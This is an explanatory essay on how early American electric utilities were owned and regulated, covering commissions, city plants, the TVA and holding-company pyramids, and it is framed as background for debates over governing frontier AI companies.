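# Ownership of early electric utilities and what it suggests for governing frontier AI

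## Electricity before 1935: the industry and its three kinds of owner

Between the 1880s and the 1940s, Americans bought electricity from three kinds of owner. Most bought it from an investor-owned utility, a private company owned by its shareholders. Some bought it from a municipal utility, which belongs to a city or town and answers to its government or voters. From the mid-1930s, a growing number of farmers bought it from a rural cooperative, a utility owned by its customers, who each have one vote. All three sold the same product, but they differed in who could dismiss the managers and who kept the money left over. Those differences make their history relevant to the newer debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Proposals for governing those companies range from regulating them like private utilities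 to putting them under public or cooperative ownership.

The electric utility industry dates from September 4, 1882, when Thomas Edison's company switched on a generating station on Pearl Street, in New York's financial district. Arc lamps already lit some streets, but they were far too bright for a home or a shop. Pearl Street sold current for incandescent bulbs to customers near its wires. Steam engines turned six 27-ton generators, and buried copper lines carried the power out. The station could supply about 7,200 lamps, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Customers lit about 400 on the first day, according to IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. Edison's company spent about $300,000 on the buildings, machinery and wires, or roughly $5,000 for each of its first 59 customers. They paid around 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy that ten 100-watt bulbs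 use in an hour, and the station was not profitable at first.

### Why the wires favored one company

Much of what Edison's company bought, above all the wires, cost the same however many customers used it. Once a line ran under a street, connecting one more shop cost little. *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?*, from the newsletter Knowledge Problem, traces the case for monopoly in electricity to this cost structure. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, which Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* defines as one that a single firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms can.

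Suppose, for example, that the wires for a district cost $10,000 a year to finance and maintain, and the power for each customer costs a further $5. One company with 1,000 customers breaks even at $15 per customer. If a rival builds a second set of wires and takes half the customers, each company needs $25 per customer. But once its wires are up, a company gains from any customer who pays more than $5, so each keeps cutting its price to take customers from the other, and neither can charge $25. Eventually they go broke or merge. If they merge, the surviving company has to pay for two sets of wires, so its customers pay $25 for service that one set could have provided for $15.

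Delos Wilcox's *Municipal Franchises* (1910) describes this cycle in streetcars, gas and telephones as well as electricity. It adds that a street has room for only so many poles and pipes, and that each new company tears it up again. By Wilcox's count, New York's Consolidated Gas Company had taken over or gained control of about seventy gas and electric companies.

A company that wanted to run wires along a public road also needed a franchise, which was permission to use the streets, often for a set number of years and usually with conditions attached. Most states had given cities broad control of their streets by 1880, so an electric company needed a franchise from the city as well as a charter from the state. Some franchises required one free public arc lamp for every fifty that the company supplied commercially, and a few Staten Island villages got free lights for their churches. The franchise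 was a city's main hold over a private company, but it weakened once the wires were in. Wilcox argued that no city would remove its lighting the day a franchise expired, and the companies bargained with that in mind.

Voters disliked monopoly, and several state constitutions forbade exclusive franchises. City councils often licensed several companies to compete on the same streets. Historians and economists still disagree about how well that worked. Neufeld, in *Selling Power* (2016), argues that starting an electric company took so much capital that few could enter, and that monopoly under government oversight was the industry's natural state from the beginning. Geddes thinks the overlapping franchises kept prices low. He draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1968 that even where one supplier is cheapest, several companies can bid for the right to be that supplier, and the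 bidding can keep the price near cost. Geddes adds that a single supplier may no longer be cheapest once demand is large enough for two companies to reach full efficiency. This point applies more to power plants than to wires, because a growing city can use the full output of two generating stations, but a second line down the same street still serves houses that the first could have served.

In Chicago, at least, competition did not last. Samuel Insull arrived in 1892 to run Chicago Edison, and within ten years he had a virtual monopoly of the city's central-station service, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Gas and Electricity*. His company had the lowest costs, and he gained the monopoly partly by charging less than his rivals.

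### High voltage and the merger wave

The area one company could serve was growing at the same time. Stations like Pearl Street, which ran on low-voltage direct current, reached only a few blocks. A wire loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much. But high voltage is dangerous indoors, and the transformer, which lowers it near the customer, works only on alternating current (current that reverses direction many times a second). George Westinghouse's company backed alternating current, and in 1896 its plant at Niagara Falls began sending power to Buffalo, more than twenty miles away.

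Long-distance transmission lines made large plants worth building. Insull installed a large steam turbine at Chicago's Fisk Street station in 1902 and connected the suburbs into one network over the next decade. *Chicago's Fisk Street Station*, an article from the period, credits high-voltage transmission with letting a few large plants do the work that many small ones had done. Nationally, the heat needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell by more than three-quarters between 1902 and 1932, and the household price per kilowatt-hour fell from just under 17 cents at the start of the century to 5.6 cents.

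Small companies that could not match those costs sold out or bought their power from a bigger neighbor. The number of generating companies fell from roughly 4,300 to about 1,600 in the 1920s (Pérez-González 2015, *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*). Engineering explains only part of this decline. A booming securities market let holding companies, whose main business is owning controlling shares in other companies, borrow heavily to buy up utilities. By 1931 the 40 largest holding companies controlled an estimated 89% of the country's power output. A utility could get cheaper power by connecting to the next town's grid, but not by sharing an owner with a utility several states away, so the merger wave is weak evidence that the industry had to become so concentrated.

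### What it means to own a utility

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined ownership in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). As he restated it in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), a firm's owners are the people who have both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings, meaning whatever remains after it has paid its costs. Control here means formal control, so shareholders who elect a board once a year count as owners even though most of them do not vote. Firms usually give both rights to the same people because those who control a firm but get none of its earnings have little reason to run it efficiently. A firm in which nobody holds both rights, such as a nonprofit, has no owner in this sense.

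Hansmann also offered a theory of which group ends up with the rights. The candidates are nearly always people who already deal with the firm as customers, workers or suppliers of capital. Dealing with a firm only by contract is costly when the firm has power over the other side. Owning it is also costly, because owners have to watch the managers, agree among themselves and absorb the losses. The efficient owner is the group for which the cost of ownership, plus the contracting costs that everyone who deals with the firm would then face, is lowest.

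It is hard to settle who should own an electric utility, because both customers and investors need protection. Customers have no other supplier, so a private monopoly can overcharge them. Orts, in a review also titled *The Ownership of Enterprise*, lists the remedies Hansmann saw: cooperative ownership, public ownership, or lobbying for price regulation. But a utility also needs a great deal of money up front, and people who commit their money for decades want protection against managers who gamble it away or pay it out to somebody else. Voting shares are the usual protection. The following account covers how each form of ownership divided the rights and who lent the money, since a lender can impose terms without having a vote.

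| Form | Who votes | Who gets the surplus | Who lends the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utility | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Shareholders | Banks and buyers of the company's bonds |
| Municipal utility | City voters, who elect the government in charge | The city treasury, or customers through lower rates | Buyers of the city's bonds |
| Rural cooperative | Member-customers, one vote each | Members, through credits and refunds | The federal government, from the mid-1930s |

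Some of these entries need qualifying. From 1907, state commissions set private utilities' prices, which limited how much surplus shareholders could collect. Cooperatives were nonprofits under the model law that federal officials drafted in 1937 (*Electrifying Rural America*, Econ Focus, 2020), but their members still had a claim on what was left over. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) points out that the cooperative credited members for the capital they had paid in and owed them refunds of excess earnings. That makes the members owners on Hansmann's definition. Hansmann also treats a democratic government as essentially a consumer cooperative, which would put the municipal utility and the rural cooperative in the same category.

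### Who had power, and from whom

The three kinds of owner differed greatly in size. Cities owned many utilities but produced little electricity. Municipal systems reached their largest share of national output, about 8%, around 1900. Their number kept rising after that, and the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, puts it at more than 3,000 by 1923. Most must have been small. Schap, in *History of municipal ownership in the electric-power industry in the United States*, finds that towns often built their own plants because they had too few people to attract private capital, though resentment of private companies' corrupting influence and the lack of effective regulation also mattered. As private networks spread, more than 1,000 municipal utilities, over a third of the total, disappeared between 1924 and 1932. By 1932 cities produced 5% of the country's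 electricity and private companies 94%. Only 33 electric cooperatives existed in the country in 1930.

The share of American homes with electricity rose from about 8% in 1907 to 67% in 1932, but most farms were left out. By 1930 nearly nine in ten urban and nonfarm rural homes had power, compared with only about one farm in ten, and this gap mattered a great deal to the politics of the 1930s. Private companies mostly judged that lines to scattered farms would never earn back their cost, and few farms got service until federal loans and cooperatives made such lines viable.

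### Accountability and three tests

Managers are accountable when identified people can learn what they do, judge it, and correct or remove them. Owning a vote and a claim on the surplus does not guarantee any of this. Hansmann concedes that where thousands of people each hold a few shares, managers may in effect appoint themselves. Jeter and colleagues found much the same in rural cooperatives. Members had little money at stake, equal votes kept any one of them from gaining enough influence to police the board, and those who missed the annual meeting generally could not vote. City voters face a different problem, since they choose a mayor on schools, taxes and policing as well as on the electric bill. People who are not owners can also hold managers accountable. A state commission, for example, could inspect a private company's accounts and refuse it a higher price.

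This report compares the owners, and later the AI companies, on safety, access and political influence. Safety covers whether managers kept electricity from killing people and burning buildings, and who made them do it. Access covers who got power, how soon and at what price. Political influence covers what owners did to the officials who were supposed to check them. It was an issue from the start. In Chicago between 1878 and 1903, promoters of gas, electric and transit companies competed for franchises by bribing the city council, a practice the Encyclopedia of Chicago describes as endemic. For frontier AI, the tests cover the harm models can do, who may use them and on what terms, and how much sway the companies have over the people who write and enforce the rules.

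## State commissions and city ownership as rival checks on private monopoly

Around 1900, city councils often had little power to help customers who complained about a private company's electric rates. The company's franchise was a contract with the city, typically for twenty to fifty years, and changing the terms required both sides' consent. Many franchises capped the price, but costs fell so fast that the caps soon stopped limiting what companies charged. *Regime Change and Corruption* (Troesken 2006) gives the example of a Cleveland gas company whose 1867 franchise allowed it to charge $3 per thousand cubic feet. By the early 1870s it was charging $2.

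Reformers offered two remedies for private monopoly. A state commission could set the company's prices and service duties while leaving it in private hands, or the city could buy or build a plant and run it. These remedies were rivals because the success of either weakened the case for the other. Voters had less reason to put their city into the electricity business if they trusted a commission to keep rates fair. Utility executives understood this, and many came to support regulation because they feared city ownership more.

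### Insull's bargain

Insull made the case for regulation in a June 1898 speech to the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. He wanted the state to give one company the exclusive right to serve a territory, in exchange for letting a public body set its charges at cost plus a reasonable profit. His main argument was that investors feared competition and so charged electric companies high interest, which customers paid in their bills. A company with a protected territory, he said, could borrow at lower rates and charge less.

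Bradley (1996), an advocate of free markets in energy, reports in *The Origins of Political Electricity* that most of Insull's fellow executives preferred to keep dealing with city councils. Insull disliked competition so much that he would have chosen city ownership over competing franchises if regulation failed. Industry opinion turned in 1907, when a committee he led warned that the waste of competition would drive the public to demand city ownership. The industry association adopted the committee's report as the lesser evil. That year the National Civic Federation, whose members came from business, labor and universities, published a three-volume study that reached much the same conclusion. Insull played a large part in that study too.

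Laws followed within months. In 1907, New York and Wisconsin set up strong commissions that became the models for other states, although Massachusetts had regulated electric companies since 1887. John Commons, a University of Wisconsin economist who had worked with Insull on the Federation's study, drafted the Wisconsin law. By Bradley's count, 33 state commissions had authority over electricity by 1915. Under the Wisconsin law, as Geddes describes it, a new company needed a certificate from the commission to enter a market. The commission also set rates and controlled the company's stock and bond issues. But the law kept city ownership available as a threat. It replaced fixed-term franchises with open-ended ones, which a city could end by buying the company's plant.

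The size of the new power plants also made city control harder. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, use census figures to estimate that by 1917 a plant needed to produce at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach the lowest cost. That was enough for about 700,000 customers at the average use of the time, far more than most cities had. A company serving twenty towns from one large plant had to bargain with twenty councils, each of which would have preferred that the other towns pay for the plant.

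### How a commission set prices

A commission worked out how much money a company could collect in a year, then approved prices that should bring in that amount:

**allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)**

Operating costs are mostly fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine or a wire over the years it lasts. The rate base is the value of the plant on which the company may earn a return. The rate of return is the percentage the commission allows, which has to cover interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

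A hypothetical company has plant worth $1 million. It spends $200,000 a year on operations, writes off $40,000 in depreciation and pays $30,000 in taxes. If the commission allows a 7% return on the plant, that adds $70,000, and the company may collect $340,000. If it expects to sell 10 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The company's shareholders profit directly only from the last term, since the first three just repay what the company spends, so they have reason to want a larger rate base. They can enlarge it honestly by building more. If investors would accept 5% and the commission allows 7%, every extra $100,000 of plant earns the company $2,000 a year more than the money costs, whether or not customers need the plant. Economists still find this bias. In *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant modeled how American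 utilities responded when natural gas undercut coal. Thirty years after such a change, a company that minimized its costs would have retired 71% more coal capacity than a regulated utility. Marginal Revolution's blog post on the study, *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026), notes that the regulated companies also build too much new gas capacity.

A cheaper way to enlarge the rate base is a write-up, which means raising the recorded value of assets above what they cost. If the company in the example persuades the commission that its plant is worth $1.5 million, its allowed revenue rises by $35,000 and its price rises to 3.75 cents, although it has built nothing. The Supreme Court left room for write-ups in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), which held that a regulated company was entitled to a fair return on the "fair value" of its property. Companies and commissions could argue for years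 over that value.

The price stays fixed between reviews, so if our company cuts its operating costs by $20,000, it keeps the savings and earns 9% until the commission next adjusts the price. That gives managers a reason to be efficient, which they would lose if the commission adjusted prices every month. Geddes points out that the delay between reviews helped the companies as long as costs were falling. It hurt them when fuel and construction costs jumped in the 1970s.

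Shareholders still chose the managers of regulated utilities. The Flaw's *Overcharged* (2026) objects that grid planners at today's utilities also answer to shareholders, and that customers have few ways to be heard. A commission's authority also stopped at the state line, which let holding companies put much of their business out of its reach.

### How a city ran its own plant

Under city ownership, the voters took the place of both the shareholders and the commission. They typically approved a bond issue to pay for the plant and elected the mayor and council, who ran it directly or through an appointed board. In most states the city could set rates without outside approval, though by 1928 seventeen state commissions regulated municipal utilities as well as private ones.

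The same made-up plant costs less to run this way, even if the city is no better at making electricity. Suppose the city can borrow at 4% and owes no taxes on the plant:

| Yearly cost | Private company | City |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Depreciation | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Taxes | $30,000 | none |
| Return or interest on $1 million | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $340,000 | $280,000 |
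| Price per kilowatt-hour | 3.4 cents | 2.8 cents |

The city can pass the $60,000 on to customers as lower rates, or it can still charge 3.4 cents and put the money in its general budget for schools or roads. Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, cites two studies that found lower property taxes per person in cities with their own electric utilities, so some cities appear to have done the latter. That choice shifts part of the city's bills from residents with valuable property to residents who use a lot of power. Voters would have to read the utility's accounts closely to notice the shift.

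Troesken defines corruption as the illicit sale of political influence and finds that it took a different form under each arrangement. Under city ownership it was mostly patronage, with politicians buying votes by handing out jobs at above-market wages. Bradley adds that people who campaigned for a city plant could expect to work there after the referendum.

An elected government might also hold rates down before an election and raise them afterward. Boylan looked for this pattern in American data from 1964 to 2014 and found that governors' elections moved private companies' rates more than either mayoral or governors' elections moved municipal rates, though the effects were small. He attributes the difference to state regulation, which gives the decision to politicians who face a larger and less informed electorate than a mayor does. Municipal rates did adjust more slowly when costs changed.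 These data come from decades after the early years of electric utilities, but they count against the idea that a commission took rates out of politics.

Small scale hurt municipal utilities the most. In 1922 they served 13% of the population with 5% of the country's electric plant. When a town's generator wore out, the town had to either buy another small, expensive one or take power from a private company's transmission line, and many took the power. The share of municipal utilities that bought electricity from private companies rose from less than a tenth in 1909 to more than a third by 1923. Towns often could not overcome their small size by joining with their neighbors, because some laws barred city systems from connecting to others and limits on city debt ruled out some larger plants.

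Once a town only distributed power that others generated, it had less reason to stay in the business, which helps explain why so many municipal systems disappeared after 1923. Holding companies bought them along with private systems, while the industry campaigned against public ownership. State commissions made selling easier to defend because they would regulate the buyer's rates.

### Who wanted the commissions

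There are two familiar accounts of why states started regulating electric utilities. In the public-interest account, electricity was a natural monopoly, city councils were too corrupt or too weak to control it, and state commissions protected customers. In the other, companies wanted protection from competitors and got the states to provide it. Economists call this capture, when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

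George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, supplied the theory behind the second account in 1971. A regulator can transfer money between customers and companies, and each side tries to win its favor with votes, campaign contributions and future jobs. The companies usually win because each has more at stake than any single customer. The $35,000 write-up above would cost each of 20,000 customers $1.75 a year, too little to justify attending a hearing, while the company would gain enough to justify hiring a good lawyer. The theory is persuasive, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler's evidence did not rule out the public-interest account.

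The best-known evidence for capture in electricity is Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978). If commissions were a response to monopoly, the states with the highest prices should have set them up first. Jarrell compared states that adopted regulation early, mostly between 1912 and 1917, with those that waited. In 1912, before regulation, utilities in the early states had 46% lower prices, 38% lower gross profits and 23% higher output than utilities in the other states. After regulation, according to Geddes, prices in the early states rose by 25% and profits by 40%. The national average price fell from 2.48 cents in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917, and Lyon and Wilson describe the result as a slower fall in prices under regulation.

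The price increase that Jarrell attributes to regulation looks bad for the commissions, but some of it might have come anyway. Unusually low prices are often a sign of a price war, and they tend to rise when the war ends. In Chicago in the late 1880s, competition drove the price of gas on the west side from $2.25 to $1. The companies then merged and raised the price by 25%, with no state commission involved.

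The other reason is that companies needed protection from city councils. Once a company has built its plant, it will keep running as long as its revenue covers fuel, wages and taxes. In the example, those come to $230,000, but the company needs $340,000 to repay its investors as well. A hostile council can push the price down until the remaining $110,000 is gone, or demand a bribe not to. The danger grew after 1900, when a number of states let cities dictate rates once a franchise expired. Investors who expected this would not pay for new plant, and customers would go without the electricity it would have supplied. On this view, a commission was a better contract, and both companies and customers could gain from it.

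Neufeld took this position in a 2008 article. Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* contrasts it with the older view, in which interest groups fought over monopoly profits and society as a whole lost. States with more generating capacity per person, and so more investment to protect, adopted regulation earlier. Knittel's *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (2006) estimated how a state's circumstances affected its chance of adopting regulation in a given year if it had not already done so. Adoption came sooner where capacity was short and where fewer homes had electricity, which suggests that residents who wanted service contributed to adoption. It also came sooner in states with a lot of industry and coal mining.

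Troesken argues in *Why Regulate Utilities?* that producers' support for a law does not show that the law was bad for everyone else. Insull wanted regulation for the sake of his own company, but he could still have been right that it would lower the cost of capital.

Lyon and Wilson tried to separate the two explanations by looking at construction instead of prices. Capture and a better contract could both raise prices, but only a better contract should make companies build more. They tracked private generating capacity in each state at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937, controlling for urban growth, manufacturing and existing capacity. Companies built less under state regulation. Lyon and Wilson estimate that without regulation, private capacity in 1937 would have been 75% higher in the average regulated state, 195% higher in fast-growing California and 2% higher in New Hampshire.

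That is the strongest evidence against the contract view, but I would not put much weight on the 75%. The effect was close to zero without an adjustment for lasting differences between states, and the basic estimate was only just statistically significant with it. Less capacity can also be good if companies stop duplicating one another's plants. Lyon and Wilson answer that output grew more slowly too, though they acknowledge that an earlier study by Hausman and Neufeld suggested the opposite.

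Their finding seems to clash with the bias toward building too much. Both could be true if a protected monopoly sells less power but uses too much plant to make each unit. Companies may also have enlarged their rate bases on paper, by writing up their assets, while they slowed actual construction. Jarrell found in a 1979 study that the recorded value of utilities' assets was abnormally high under state regulation.

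### Did regulation lower prices?

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested whether state commissions lowered electricity prices, which most economists then assumed they did. About a third of the states still had no commission in the early 1920s, so they compared prices in states with and without one, allowing for incomes, fuel costs, urbanization and hydroelectric power. They found that regulation changed prices by less than 5%, and the effect was statistically weak. The paper helped persuade a generation of economists that regulation did little for customers.

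Stigler and Friedland's estimate of the effect of regulation was wrong. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, reran the analysis on the original data and described the errors in the Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the effect look about ten times smaller than it was, and an error with logarithms shrank it further. The corrected estimates showed prices about a quarter lower and output more than 50 percent higher in regulated states, but the result was still statistically weak.

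The corrected study found lower prices in regulated states, and Jarrell found that regulation raised prices, but both can be right. If the 1912 price in the late-regulating states is set at 100, Jarrell's early-regulating states start at 54, and a 25% increase takes them only to about 68. A snapshot in the early 1920s would show regulated states a third cheaper, even though regulation had raised their prices. Stigler and Friedland's comparison does not separate the effect of the commissions from the low prices that many of these states had before regulation.

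Emmons (1997) studied utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942 and found that regulation, public ownership and competition each lowered prices. This probably differs from Jarrell's result because the alternative to state regulation had changed. In 1912 the alternative in many cities was a council that licensed rival companies. By 1930 the rivals had mostly merged, and the alternative was an unregulated private monopoly. A commission could easily raise prices where companies had been competing and still lower them where a monopoly had been free to set its own.

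### Were city plants any better?

*Property Rights versus Public Spirit* (Hausman and Neufeld 1991) provides the cleanest early comparison of city and private plants. It uses plant-level data that the US Commissioner of Labor collected in 1897 and 1898, before nearly all state regulation, so the commissions could not distort the result. Hausman and Neufeld measured how far each plant fell short of the best performance that any plant in the sample had achieved with the same inputs. City plants were significantly more efficient than private ones.

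Bradley objects that nobody has explained why city employees would have had better morale or made better use of local knowledge. He also cites a 1932 study that found municipal rates substantially higher than private ones after correcting for taxes. His first objection is fair, but it is not evidence that the measurement was wrong. A more serious limit is that the 1890s plants were small and local whoever owned them, so the result does not show that a town could match a large private network in 1925.

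*Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) has the widest evidence on prices, with data on more than 15,000 markets. Earlier researchers, using a sample of large cities, had found that public utilities charged less than private ones. Kitchens and Jaworski found that for typical household use the gap was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. They attribute this to the threat of a change of owner. A private company that overcharged risked a vote to replace it with a city plant, and city officials who ran a plant badly risked losing the next election or having to sell the plant.

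If the threat of city ownership held down private utilities' rates, comparing private and city utilities understates what city ownership did, because customers of private utilities benefited too. But the two would also charge the same if ownership made no difference, so we need other evidence to show that the threat worked.

### The yardstick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

A commission judging whether a company's costs are reasonable mostly has to rely on the company's own books. A public utility selling the same product offers a comparison. Using a public utility's prices to judge private ones is called yardstick competition, and it can work even if the two never compete for the same customer. If the public plant charges 3 cents a kilowatt-hour and the private one charges 6, the private company is under pressure to explain the difference, and its customers have a reason to ask for a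 public plant of their own.

Franklin Roosevelt campaigned on this in his 1932 run for president. Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's How FDR Explained Making Electricity Public* reports that federal investigations had found power companies overcharging customers. In a speech in Portland, Oregon, Roosevelt said that private companies should normally supply electricity, under regulation. But he called a community's right to run its own utility a "birch rod" to keep in the cupboard for when scolding failed, and he proposed four large federal power projects as national yardsticks.

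One of the four became the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and generate power along the Tennessee River. It sold electricity wholesale, giving priority to public bodies and cooperatives. Its contracts set their resale rates, which made the yardstick visible on household bills. Under the first schedule, a home paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month and 2 cents for the next 150. Fifty kilowatt-hours cost $1.50, compared with about $2.80 at the national average household price.

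Private companies said the yardstick was rigged, and they had a point. In the example above, the city undercuts the private company by 0.6 cents because it pays no taxes and borrows at lower rates, not because it runs its plant better. Bradley cites 1937 figures that put the tax rate at 14% for private utilities and under 2% for the average municipal one. Comparisons with the TVA had a further problem because its dams also served flood control and shipping. Someone had to decide how much of each dam's cost to charge to electricity customers, and a lower share made the private companies look worse. A regulator could correct for taxes and interest, but there was no obviously right way to divide a dam's cost among its uses.

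The TVA could threaten private utilities even if it was not a fair comparison with them. A town that could buy cheap federal power no longer needed a large plant of its own, only local wires, which it could build or buy. This removed the problem of small scale that had driven towns to sell their systems in the 1920s. Commonwealth and Southern, the holding company that owned the main private utilities in the region, fought the TVA in court for years before giving up in 1939 and selling its Tennessee company's electric system to the TVA and local public distributors for about $78 million.

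Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, concludes from statistical comparisons that the New Deal's mix of direct and indirect competition worked better than the traditional regulation of protected monopolies. This fits Kitchens and Jaworski's finding that the price gap disappeared between 1935 and 1940. The yardstick's own effect is hard to isolate because Congress was also breaking up the holding companies in those years and the economy was recovering. But these findings suggest that commissions and city ownership were more useful together than either was alone, since a private company that could wear down a commission still had to worry about losing its customers to a public plant.

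## How holding companies controlled utilities with little money

State commissions regulated operating companies, which owned the plant and wires and served the customers. By the 1920s most operating companies belonged to holding companies. Of the private electric companies that Pérez-González studied, 86% were part of a holding company group in 1935. A commission could set an operating company's prices, but it usually had no authority over the holding company that picked the operating company's managers, lent it money and sold it services.

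### Electric Bond and Share

Young electric companies needed generators and wire long before they could pay for them. General Electric, which made the equipment, often took their stocks and bonds as part of the price. In 1905 it set up Electric Bond and Share to hold these securities, under Sidney Mitchell, who had worked with Insull in Edison's business. Few investors wanted the bonds of a single small-town electric company. Electric Bond and Share could raise money more easily by selling its own securities, because its income came from many towns.

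Electric Bond and Share also sold the utilities engineering, financial and advisory services, according to the federal court decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Smith* (1932). General Electric gave up its stake in the company in 1924. By the mid-1930s, Electric Bond and Share was the country's second-largest utility group and operated in 31 states, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*.

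Holding shares was also simpler than merging. Each operating company had its own agreements with the towns it served. Pérez-González notes that these agreements made merging the companies more costly than putting them under a common owner.

### Building a pyramid

A holding company could control a utility by paying for only a small part of it. For example, an operating company with $100 million of assets might have raised $50 million from bonds, $25 million from preferred stock and $25 million from common stock. Bondholders are lenders who collect fixed interest. Preferred stockholders collect a fixed dividend before common stockholders get anything, and they usually have no vote. Only the common stock votes in this example, so a holding company could choose the board by buying just over half of it, for about $12.5 million.

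The buyer can be a holding company that raised its $12.5 million in the same proportions. Its voting stock is then worth about $3.1 million, and half of that, $1.56 million, controls both companies. If a second holding company raises the money for that stake in the same way, half of its voting stock costs only $195,000. The result is a pyramid, with an operating company at the bottom and layers of holding companies above it.

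Let v be the share of each company's capital that carries votes, and assume that half of the votes gives control. Each link in the chain then multiplies the money needed by v/2. Controlling assets of A from n links away takes:

**A × (v/2)^n**

With A at $100 million and v at 25%, control takes $12.5 million through one link, $1.56 million through two and $195,000 through three. Control often cost less, because thousands of small stockholders rarely voted together, so a large minority stake was enough to win. If 20% of the votes gives control, three links reduce the amount needed to $12,500.

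Some real pyramids were about this steep. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes five utility groups in 1931. In each, the holders of common stock worth less than 1% of the group's assets controlled the whole group.

### Borrowing at every level

Each company in the chain had its own bondholders and preferred stockholders to pay. If a company raises half its capital from bonds paying 5% and a quarter from preferred stock paying 6%, it owes $2.50 in interest and $1.50 in preferred dividends on every $100 of capital. The common stockholders get whatever is left.

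If the operating company earns $7 million on its $100 million of assets, it owes $4 million and has $3 million left for $25 million of common stock, a return of 12%. The first holding company owns only some of that stock, so it also earns 12% on its assets. It owes 4% of its assets and keeps 8%, and because common stock is only a quarter of its capital, its common stockholders earn 32%. Repeating the calculation for the top company gives its common stockholders a return of 112%.

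| Return on common stock | Operating earnings of $7 million | Operating earnings of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company | 12% | 4% |
| First holding company | 32% | 0% |
| Top holding company | 112% | No income, so it defaults on its bonds |

The top company can't cover its interest once operating earnings drop below about $5.16 million, 26% less than $7 million. At that point, the operating company still earns twice the interest it owes its own bondholders. The utility in the previous section's example, which collected $340,000 to earn a $70,000 return, would lose 26% of that return if its revenue fell by only about 5% and its costs stayed the same.

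William Ripley, a Harvard economist, explained this effect in a 1927 book. Robert Healy, an SEC commissioner, later told Harvard business graduates that many investors apparently did not believe Ripley's warning (Healy 1939).

By the SEC's count, 53 holding companies with more than $1.6 billion of publicly held securities went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936, compared with 36 operating utilities with $345 million. In 1927 there were roughly 24 operating companies for every electric holding company, so holding companies were far more likely to go bankrupt.

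The people in charge of a group could keep control even after their investment was wiped out. Healy described a group with $461 million of capital, of which common stock and accumulated profits made up 0.9%. The group owed its preferred stockholders $24.3 million in missed dividends. After he subtracted these, the common stock was worth less than nothing, but its owners still ran the group.

### How money moved up the chain

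Dividends carried little of the operating company's profit to the top, because the other stockholders at each layer took their share. In the example with three links, the person at the top owns half of a company that owns half of a company that owns half of the operating company's common stock. An extra dollar of the operating company's profit brings that person 12.5 cents. If the top company also owns a business that sells services to the operating company, an extra dollar of profit on those services brings the person 50 cents.

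Customers of the operating company could pay for the parent's profit on services as well as the services themselves, because the state commission's revenue formula counted service fees as an operating cost. Suppose the made-up utility from the previous section spends $200,000 a year on operations, including $15,000 for engineering and accounting that its parent provides at cost. If the parent starts charging $30,000, allowed revenue rises from $340,000 to $355,000 and the price rises from 3.4 to 3.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. The commission still reports that the company earns 7% on its plant, but the group now earns 8.5%.

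Fees for supervising construction went into the rate base instead. If a parent adds $10,000 of profit to the cost of a new line, customers pay a 7% return on it, or $700 a year, plus depreciation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the industry at the Senate's request from 1928 to 1935. It found that profits on service contracts in some instances ranged from 50% to more than 300% of the cost of the services. These are examples of abuse, so they do not show what a typical company paid. Healy said that not all the fees were exorbitant or unearned, but he described two groups whose service company hired an outside firm to do the work, charged the operating companies more than the firm charged, and kept the difference.

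Overcharging could harm customers even if rates didn't rise. Generating costs were falling quickly, and an operating company that showed high profits risked having the commission cut its rates. A large service fee made its profits look ordinary. In the first section of the 1935 Act, Congress listed the prevention of voluntary rate reductions among the harms of overcapitalized groups.

Write-ups raised the rate base more directly. In the earlier example, a $500,000 write-up added $35,000 a year to customers' bills. Among 91 operating companies that the FTC examined, write-ups made up about $599 million, or 18%, of the $3.3 billion in recorded assets. Healy said that company officers or affiliated firms often made the appraisals. One group used an apparently independent engineer for years. Subpoenaed bank records then revealed that his fees went into an account he could not draw on. The money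 belonged to one of the men who controlled the group, and the engineer was his salaried employee.

Holding companies had a strong motive for write-ups because they bid against one another for utilities and overpaid. In 1931 an Insull company paid about $23 million for the utility serving Gary, Indiana, whose tangible plant had a book value of $7.5 million. At a 7% return, that plant would have earned $525,000 a year. If the buyer had borrowed the whole price at 5%, the interest would have been $1.15 million a year. Unless the commission accepted a much higher value for the plant, someone's investment was going to fail.

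Customers paid for a write-up only if the commission allowed it into the rate base. Investors could lose whether or not it did, because holding companies sold securities against the inflated values, and the buyers took the loss when those values fell.

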